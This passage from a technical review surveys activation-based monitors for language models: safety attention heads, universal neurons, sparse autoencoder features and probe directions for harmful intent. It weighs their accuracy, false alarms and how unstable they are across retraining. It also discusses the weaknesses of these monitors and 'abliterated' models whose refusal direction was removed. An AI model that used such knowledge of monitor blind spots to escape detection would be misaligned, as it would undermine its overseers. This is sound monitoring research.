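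Across 13 datasets, the monitors for the five models in the main comparison had average accuracies between 0.890 and 0.921. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.920 as a judge of the same prompts. The monitors did worse on some datasets. On AEGIS-2, a safety dataset kept out of training, they scored between 0.70 and 0.75, against 0.80 for GPT-5-mini.

Abundant training data can make it hard to tell which heads are most useful. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, fitted a probe to each head in models that accept both images and text. When they trained on 10% of a benchmark, the probes on more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate. They then cut the training data to as few as two examples and repeated the test 20 times. Only a small group of heads, which they called safety heads, did well consistently.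 The final detector is a single classifier that takes the vectors of the best safety heads together as input.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these heads, which a successful probe can't show. Switching off 32 of them reduced refusals of malicious prompts by 15% and barely affected the model's general abilities. Switching off 64 seriously damaged those abilities.

Keeping more heads can make a detector less accurate. As Zheng and colleagues added heads, their detector kept improving on the benchmark it was trained on, but its accuracy on a second benchmark peaked at about 16 to 40 heads and then fell. Song and colleagues found a similar peak, and the decline after it was clearest in models with uncensored fine-tuning. The weaker heads may mostly add patterns specific to the training examples. With a well-chosen set of heads, the detector that Zheng and colleagues trained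 on one benchmark was 88.6% accurate on the other, about 10 points below a detector trained on that second benchmark.

The detector also raised false alarms. On the main benchmark, it cut the success rate of attacks on the model LLaVA from 87% to under 4%, but the share of harmless requests LLaVA answered fell from 95% to 90%. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would probably consider that too large a drop.

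| Monitor | What it reads from each head | How it selects heads | Heads kept | Selection repeated for each model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Share of attention on instructions rather than data | A penalty sets the other heads' weights to zero | About 10 for presence and 100–300 for obedience on Qwen3-8B | Yes, and for each task |
| Song and colleagues | Output vector | Accuracy of each head's probe on validation examples | 16 | Yes |
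| Zheng and colleagues | Output vector | Accuracy of each head's probe after training on very few examples | A few dozen at most for the best transfer to new data | Yes |

These results are replications, so they don't show that the same heads would work in a different model. The instability that Bali and colleagues measured may not matter much to an operator who repeats the search at every release. Only the obedience probe needs new labels, which come from running the attacks on the new model. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, 100 labelled examples were enough for an AUROC above 0.95, so collecting the labels is manageable for attacks that are easy to generate.

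Fine-tuning should disturb the heads less than retraining from scratch, and some evidence suggests that they keep part of their role. Song and colleagues fitted probes to four versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the standard chat model, an uncensored one, one with extra safety training and one trained on malicious material. Many of the probes' weight vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.265 across versions, which is three standard deviations above chance for vectors of 128 numbers. This suggests that the versions share some structure. But a similarity of 0.265 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so two probes can exceed this threshold and still point in quite different directions.

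The selection of heads can also change. Song and colleagues selected heads mostly from the middle layers, but in strongly safety-trained models the selection shifted towards later layers. Zheng and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning raised LLaVA's refusal rate from 42% to 81% and increased the number of safety heads. An operator who keeps the old list of heads after safety fine-tuning may miss some of the best ones.

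### Neurons with counterparts in other models

Two years before the large study of heads, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about neurons in their paper *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five models with the design of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random seed. Since the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, they compared each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four by computing the correlation between the two neurons' values across all the tokens.

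With so many candidates, some high correlations will arise even if individual neurons have no special role. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also compared each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in the other model, and subtracted the best score they got that way:

excess correlation of neuron i = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

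If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.85 and the best mixture reaches 0.30, the excess is 0.55. A neuron counted as universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (a little over 1%) met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

These percentages depend on a cut-off that Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. A neuron with a best match of 0.6 and a best mixture of 0.3 has a recognisable counterpart but doesn't count. However, the models shared a design and training data, so models from two different developers would probably have fewer neurons in common.

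The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. They were inactive for most tokens and strongly active for a few, as expected of neurons that each represent a single concept. Some respond to a particular letter, one to a comma in the preceding token, and another to medical text. These properties are much simpler than deception or harmful intent, so the universal neurons may be of little use for monitoring misconduct.

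Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 small models at three points in training to see when universal neurons appear, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. This share depends heavily on the cut-off used. At three quarters, it would have been 11.33% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cut-off of 0.6.

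More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest near the middle, much like the stability of heads. This is mildly encouraging for a monitor that has to keep working after further training. However, correlation doesn't depend on scale. If further training doubled all of a neuron's values, its correlations would stay the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off more often.

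Universal neurons also seem to be important to the model's predictions. When Nandan and colleagues set all of them to zero, the predictions changed substantially, and those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Setting all the other neurons to zero changed little, even though they make up about 94% of the total. These results come from one small model design and should be repeated on larger models before a designer relies on them.

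### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can be useful within its own model even if it has no counterpart in other models. Many researchers had doubted even that, because so many neurons are polysemantic, and had turned to features learned by sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with these features in Llama 3.1 8B.

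They used a grammar task. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. They measured the preference as the difference between the raw scores of the two verbs, then looked for a small circuit of neurons or features that could reproduce it. To test a circuit, they kept its units as they were and replaced every other unit of the same kind with its average value. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

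faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no circuit) / (preference of the full model − preference with no circuit)

"No circuit" means that every unit is set to its average value. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with no circuit and 4.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also ran the opposite test, replacing only the circuit's units and checking that the preference disappeared.

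They chose the units by estimating each one's effect on the preference. They multiplied the change in the unit's value between the singular and plural sentences by the preference's sensitivity to that value, and kept the units with the largest results. They calculated the sensitivity with the model's nonlinear steps frozen for each sentence. This gave better circuits than the usual method in most comparisons and needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

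Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful, and they were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had read the MLP block's output, which is in the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. Reading the neurons' own values, just after the nonlinear function, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

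Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of their 50 questions about state capitals, changing the strength of a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

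This is good evidence that neurons are useful units within one model, but it doesn't show that they match across models, because faithfulness compares a circuit only with the model it came from. If we reordered Llama's neurons, a 200-neuron circuit would still be just as faithful, but most of its neurons would have different indices. A retrained model could differ even more, for instance by splitting one neuron's function among several. So small circuits are compatible with the finding that only 1 to 5% of neurons have close counterparts in another training run.

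The six groups in the capitals example match the steps that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model, using features from cross-layer transcoders. If the match is real, both models reach the answer through similar steps, even though different units carry them out. But some agreement was to be expected, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand while replicating that earlier study.

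Arora and colleagues measured how well a circuit reproduces a known behaviour, but not how often an alarm based on its neurons would be right, so their results don't show how well it would work as a monitor. Neurons are convenient for an operator because they come with the model. After retraining, the operator can start looking for useful neurons immediately, but somebody has to train a new sparse autoencoder, or at least check the old one, before using its features.

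## Features learned by sparse autoencoders and similar methods

A sparse autoencoder trained a second time on the same language model may learn different features. An operator therefore needs to know whether two dictionaries of features match when they come from the same model, as well as when they come from different models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) write its two steps as follows in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

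z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation h by the matrix W_enc, which gives one number per feature. The function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero, and the result z is the sparse code. Each feature also has a fixed direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength in z and adds them up to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

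loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty is often the sum of the strengths in z, and α sets the penalty's weight.

The three colours from the superposition example make a small dictionary. Let the encoder and decoder both use the arrows red (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), with no constants, and let σ set negative numbers to zero. If blue is on at strength 2, then h = (−1, −1.74). The encoder computes about −1 for red, −1 for green and 2 for blue, so the code is (0, 0, 2), and the decoder recovers h. The code (1, 1, 3) would give the same reconstruction, because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. But with α = 0.1 its loss is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for (0, 0, 2), so training pushes the encoder towards the code with one active feature.

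If red and green are both on at strength 1, this SAE finds the right two features but gives each a strength of only about 0.5. Real SAEs also make errors, so researchers usually report the explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

Many newer SAEs use a hard limit instead of a penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a TopK SAE with about 512,000 features and k = 64 on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

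After an SAE is trained, a person or a language model has to work out what each feature means, typically from the texts that activate it most. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a linear probe, by contrast, as a dictionary with one entry, whose meaning comes from the labels used to train it.

A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. A transcoder's features are therefore meant to describe what the block computes, and researchers mostly use them to trace circuits.

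### Training the dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

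Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared. In a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even these figures may overstate the overlap, since two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart.

The features that the two SAEs didn't share often had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. So a single SAE probably misses many features that a researcher would find meaningful.

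Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a similar decoder direction. On average, 75% did. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the runs), and 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). This looks better than the result for Pythia, probably in part because the dictionary was half the size and the encoder directions didn't have to match.

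The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable features. These results are reassuring for a monitor that looks for a broad, common concept, but less so for one that looks for rare misconduct, which may well depend on rarely active features.

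The type of SAE makes a large difference, as these results for the same GPT-2 layer show:

| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design is much more stable but reconstructs the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues could avoid this trade-off, but they first had to train several TopK SAEs. They then kept the features that recurred most often across these SAEs and briefly trained a new SAE that started from them.

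### When the region recurs but the feature doesn't

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. Similarly, two people can use different directions to describe positions on the same flat map, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

One test of this explanation used artificial activations made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in other runs only about 25% of the time.

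This suggests that a monitor should combine several features from a region instead of relying on one. However, the regions in GPT-2 have many more dimensions than a plane. The unstable features' subspace had an effective dimension about 60% as large as that of the full residual stream, so knowing that two runs share this subspace doesn't narrow down where a particular concept lies.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

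Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how closely an SAE trained on little data matches one trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose. For one type of TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%.

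By contrast, the SAE trained on 25 million tokens had reconstruction close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the best single feature for a concept was about as accurate as in the 500-million-token run. Two dictionaries can therefore do equally well on tests while containing different features. In one pair of moderately similar features, the one from the small run responded to medical terms and the other to mathematical expressions and code. If an alarm were moved to the closest feature in a new dictionary, it could respond to the wrong concept.

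Ghosh and colleagues prove that the two dictionaries would match completely with enough data, under conditions that include the ideal dictionary being unique and training coming close to finding it. The plateau in GPT-2 suggests that at least one of the conditions fails in practice.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Some transcoder features recur because they are copies of single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

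In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. They were active so often that they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random start. In the smallest pair, with about 32,000 features each, about 94% of the neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with about 9% of the rest. This makes sense because retraining the transcoder doesn't change the neurons. Many of the other features barely moved from their random starting directions (their median similarity to the start was 0.48 in a TopK transcoder), so a different start produces different features.

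Neuron features also reflected the block's computation best. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder's output and the real block's output change when the input changes slightly. The similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for the neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features together.

They conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP block, which is slightly stronger than their data support. In a transcoder with a million features, 22,000 recurred in the other run, and fewer than half of those were neuron features. JumpReLU transcoders also had many recurring features that weren't copies of neurons. But the million-feature transcoder had about 30 times as many features as the smallest one and only about twice as many that recurred.

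If a useful feature is a copy of a neuron, the operator may be able to monitor the neuron without using the transcoder. Monitoring then no longer depends on the transcoder's random initialization. This doesn't help if the developer retrains the language model from scratch, since few neurons have close counterparts in another training run.

### Dictionaries from different models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features have a similar arrangement in different models, even if the individual directions differ. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then compared the decoder directions of the paired features in two ways:

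- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) looks for combinations of coordinates in each space that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

For sparse autoencoder features from middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Stretching one feature space relative to the other changes the distances that RSA compares but has little effect on SVCCA. The gap between the scores may therefore mean that the two spaces are similar only after some stretching, which would affect a monitor that relies on distances.

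Groups of related features often matched well between models too. For 24 features about emotions, the SVCCA similarity between two Pythia models was 0.83, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the feature pairs. Features about countries also matched between the Pythia models, but the match between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B was not statistically significant.

These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues dropped feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, along with pairs that had no keyword in common, and typically kept about 20%. The two models in each comparison were also closely related and shared a tokenizer.

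In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for several models at once, so that features don't have to be matched afterwards. They used four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is meant to represent the same thing in all four.

During training, all the models receive the same passage. SharedSAE scales their codes to the same length, adds them, and keeps the same features for every model, namely those with the highest totals. Half of the time, it selects the features using only one randomly chosen model's code, so that the dictionary later works with only one model running. Each decoder must reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's code and from the other models' codes.

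The shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance of four separate SAEs. Its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features trained separately and matched afterwards. Feature descriptions carried over fairly well, but this test included only the 17% of features whose description was clear in at least one model. The features' roles matched less closely, as scores for how well a feature reflects the input and how it affects the output correlated at only about 0.5 across models.

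The most useful result for an operator is that Ognev and colleagues reused a dictionary on new models. They froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder on unlabelled text. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, the reconstruction was as good as with an SAE trained for that model alone. The old feature descriptions then apply to the new model without new labels. This is close to transfer in the sense used here, although the operator would still have to check any threshold.

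SharedSAE shows that different models can use a common dictionary, but not that separate training would lead to one, because its training rewards agreement directly. Retraining the shared dictionary from other random starts changed the reconstruction very little, but similar reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features, as Ghosh and colleagues found for ordinary SAEs.

### Moving a dictionary by stitching

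An operator who already has an SAE for one model can also try to move it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a linear map plus a shift from one model's residual stream to another's:

h_B ≈ h_A P + b

They fitted a second map in the opposite direction and trained the two together, so that mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it as little as possible. To use model A's SAE on model B, they mapped B's activation to A, applied the SAE and mapped the result back. The maps are linear apart from a constant shift, so they could fold the maps into the SAE's weights and get a new SAE for B.

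Researchers transferred sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from smaller to larger models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. The transferred SAEs were clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model, partly because a dictionary from a smaller model can only cover as many dimensions as that model has. But on Pythia-160M, further training of a transferred SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

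In GPT-2, features tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while some features tied to content transferred well and others badly. Chen and colleagues distinguished the two kinds by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, for example turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. A feature for the last comma in a list is active in both versions, while a feature for food is active only in the first. A monitor for harmful requests would rely on content features, so an operator would have to check each one after transferring it.

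The two models in each pair came from the same family and used the same tokenizer. Fine-tuning a model probably changes less than replacing it with a larger one. Chen and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs usually transferred between a base model and its chat version.

### Features against plain probes

Even a perfectly stable dictionary would be of little use for alarms if a plain probe worked better. To build a monitor from features, researchers usually compute each feature's average strength in positive and negative examples, keep the features with the largest differences, and train a linear classifier on those.

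Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The SAE probes didn't consistently beat the baselines. Kantamneni and Engels had given a positive verdict on early results in a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", but this led them to a much more negative one. The result fits Google DeepMind's finding on harmful intent.

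The way a monitor combines tokens turned out to matter a great deal. If it reads only the last token, it can miss a feature that was active once in the middle of a long text. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens solves this, and it improved the SAE probes. But a plain probe can also learn which tokens to read. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) defines such an attention probe, whose score is

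score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), with a = softmax(q · h₁, q · h₂, …)

where hₜ is the activation at token t, q is a learned vector that sets how much each token counts, and v is a learned vector that scores it. Once Kantamneni and Engels used an attention probe as the baseline, most of the SAE probes' advantage disappeared.

Tillman and Mossing, of OpenAI, got more favourable results for SAEs. They tested monitors on GPT-4o for harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. With enough labelled examples, a probe on the maximum strengths of 1,000 SAE features beat a plain probe on the last token for everything except sentiment. For harassment, a probe on only ten features, few enough for a person to inspect by hand, also did well when labels were plentiful.

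Their comparison did not include an attention probe, so part of the advantage may again have come from reading all the tokens. Taking the maximum of the raw activations doesn't work as a substitute, because single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. The SAE probes also lost more accuracy than the plain ones under some changes in the data, such as when Tillman and Mossing trained both on English text and tested them on other languages.

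Tillman and Mossing got results at least as good as the SAE probe's without using an SAE. They added a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, ran the model on it and trained a plain probe on the last token's activation. This prompted probe needed the fewest labels, matched the SAE probe when labels were plentiful and generalised better. However, the model has to process the text again with the question. They recommend SAE probes where that extra computation isn't available but the operator has the resources to train an SAE. Training theirs took 136 billion tokens of text, plus nearly 8 billion for fine-tuning.

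Results from 2026 mostly support the sceptics:

- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known exactly. Plain probes had an average F1 of 0.974, and the best type of SAE about 0.88. (F1 combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect.) Noisy labels therefore can't explain the gap.
- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. With five features per task, these came within 3–8% of fully trained SAEs, so much of the accuracy doesn't depend on learning good directions.
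- Shabalin and Piotrowski found that small sets of neurons matched or beat transcoder features on the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, for all eight transcoders they tested.

Transcoder features were better than neurons at recognising particular two-word phrases. For 76% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase. This was almost never true of the chosen neurons, even though their average AUROC was 0.988. A high AUROC on a task like this therefore doesn't show that a unit represents the concept, and something else could trigger an alarm set at a high threshold.

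The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that positive and negative studies used different features, baselines and ways of combining tokens, so their results need not conflict. Still, none of these results gives an operator with labelled examples a good reason to prefer SAE features to a well-designed probe.

### Looking for problems without labels

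All these comparisons start from a labelled target, which suits probes, but an operator can't label examples of a problem that nobody has thought of. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so a researcher can check which features are active in a strange transcript and may find something unexpected. Ognev and colleagues describe a related use called model diffing, in which researchers train one dictionary on both a model and its fine-tuned version, then look for features that only one of the two models uses. This could show an operator what an update has changed before anyone knows what to test for.

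*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project by Kantamneni and colleagues, presents a similar view. It describes further work on "some more ambitious vision of SAEs" as reasonable but warns against believing that current SAEs are great.

The instability of features weakens this defence but doesn't refute it. If a third of a dictionary's features appear in none of eight others, failing to find a worrying feature is weak evidence that the model is safe. Training several dictionaries would help, but it takes more computation. A plausible description of a feature also doesn't show that the model learned it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. Far fewer of those features recurred across runs, so checking whether a feature recurs is a useful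 safeguard.

A researcher who finds a worrying feature can use it to build a training set for a plain probe, then base the alarm on the probe instead of the feature. They would collect texts that activate the feature, label them, and add examples that the feature missed. The probe would run without the SAE, and after a model update the operator could refit it with the same texts if the label describes a property of the input.

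## Directions in the residual stream

A plain probe on the residual stream needs no dictionary, but its designer still has to choose a direction. Different methods can find quite different directions from the same labelled examples.

### Class means and logistic regression

The simplest method averages the activations of the harmful examples, averages those of the harmless ones, and subtracts:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

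where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and the constant b that make the labels most probable, treating 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) as the probability that an example is harmful. Unlike the mean difference, it takes account of how much activations vary within each class.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers. Harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (2, 2), so the mean difference points along (1, 1) and gives both numbers equal weight. But the second number is noisier. Within each class, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 3. If both follow bell curves and vary independently, the best direction divides each difference by its variance:

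(2/1, 2/9), which is proportional to (9, 1)

This is the Fisher discriminant. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, logistic regression converges to the same direction for such classes if it has enough data. The directions (1, 1) and (9, 1) are about 39 degrees apart. Cohen's d, the gap between the classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class, is 4/√10, or about 1.26, for (1, 1) and 20/√90, or about 2.11, for (9, 1). The corresponding AUROCs are 0.81 and 0.93.

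A probe can also give weight to a number that contains no information about harm. If the first number is a harm signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone, a probe can subtract the second from the first to leave only the signal. The mean difference would ignore the second number. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) therefore calls a probe's direction a filter, which is good for reading a concept, and the mean difference a pattern, which shows how activations move when the concept changes.

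A filter depends on the noise in its training examples, so refitting can change it more than it changes a mean difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares five versions of each probe, each trained with a different part of the data held out. The least similar pair of weight vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in a Llama model and 0.84 in a Qwen model. For the mean differences, it was 0.99.

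Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, and a designer may have only a few hundred labelled examples. Many directions then separate the training examples perfectly, and there are too few examples to estimate the noise in every direction. Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by adding a constant λ to the variances before dividing. In the example, λ = 7 gives (2/8, 2/16), which points along (2, 1), and a very large λ gives almost the same direction as the mean difference.

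Mean differences and logistic regression often detect a property about equally well. Marks and Tegmark reported this for true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives average AUROCs of 0.724 for mean differences and 0.721 for logistic regression on medical questions. The two methods can still find very different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, both methods separated the classes, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.069.

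Good training data can improve the mean difference. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a designer pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, whatever the two share cancels out.

### A harmful-intent direction in 12 models

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested how widely this approach works, using 12 models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family had three versions: a base model, a chat model, and an "abliterated" model, which is the chat model with its weights edited to remove the direction that leads to refusals. These models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of Qwen3.5 with up to 9 billion.

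For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful requests from one dataset and 100 harmless instructions from another, then used 50 more of each to choose the layer. The harmful requests all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones mostly didn't, so a detector that used only the final punctuation mark would have reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation first. Other datasets may well contain similar differences that are harder to spot.

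Llorente-Saguer combined each request's tokens by max-pooling, which takes each coordinate's highest value across the tokens. The mean difference then had an average AUROC of 0.975. Llorente-Saguer also adjusted the mean difference to increase a smooth approximation of the AUROC, which rises as each harmful request scores further above each harmless one. The adjusted direction had an average AUROC of 0.982. It was only about 9 degrees from the mean difference on average, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 80% of harmful requests, while the mean difference caught 71%.

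The fitted directions also worked on data from other sources. Llorente-Saguer tested them on harmful requests from two new benchmarks, against both ordinary instructions and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The average AUROC was between 0.961 and 0.979 for the four pairings of harmful and harmless data, and the lowest for any single model was 0.941. All the tests used single, undisguised English messages, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

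Removing refusals barely affected detection. In the results for individual models, the AUROC of the second direction differed by at most 0.007 between a chat model and its abliterated version, slightly more than the 0.003 in the paper's summary. The hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 83% to 72% in Qwen2.5, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the other families changed less. Detection worked about as well on the base models, which had no chat training, as on the chat models. The residual stream therefore contains information about harm whether or not the model refuses harmful requests, and a monitor may still be useful on a model that no longer refuses them.

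Two of the four dedicated safety classifiers in the comparison did better than the probe. At the same false-alarm rate, WildGuard caught more than 99% of harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 93%, and ShieldGemma caught 30%. But each of these classifiers needs a separate pass through a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which took 50 to 90 milliseconds, while the probe added about 4 milliseconds.

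### The direction depends on how it is read

Llorente-Saguer mainly cautions that these results don't identify a single harm direction in each model. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to max-pooled activations and another to the activation at the last token before the reply, using the same formatted prompts and layer for both. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, which Llorente-Saguer calls near-orthogonal. There is still some overlap, because their cosine similarity is about 0.3, while random directions in such large spaces have a similarity very close to 0.

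To test whether the two directions relied on the same information, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new one. The AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 with last-token reading but changed by at most 0.02 with max-pooling. Much of the harm signal therefore lies in a single direction for each way of reading the stream, but the direction differs between the two.

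When Llorente-Saguer swapped the readings, both directions still detected harm, with AUROCs of at least 0.91. This is possible because the classes can differ along several directions. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and each separates the classes to some extent.

There are at least two explanations for the difference. The last-token direction is calculated the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so it may partly reflect the coming refusal instead of the harm in the request. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But the two readings could also be different views of one feature, and Llorente-Saguer's measurements don't show which explanation is right. An operator who records a direction should therefore also record the layer, the prompt format, the tokens used and how they were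 combined. A researcher comparing two models has to keep all of these the same, or a difference in method could look like a difference between the models.

Another disadvantage of max-pooling is that it depends on the stream's arbitrary coordinates. Suppose a request has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the maximum is (2, 3). If we rotate the stream by 90 degrees, the tokens become (0, 2) and (−3, 0), and their maximum is (0, 2), whereas rotating the original maximum gives (−3, 2). Rotating the probe along with the model therefore restores the old scores for a single token's activation, but not for a max-pooled one.

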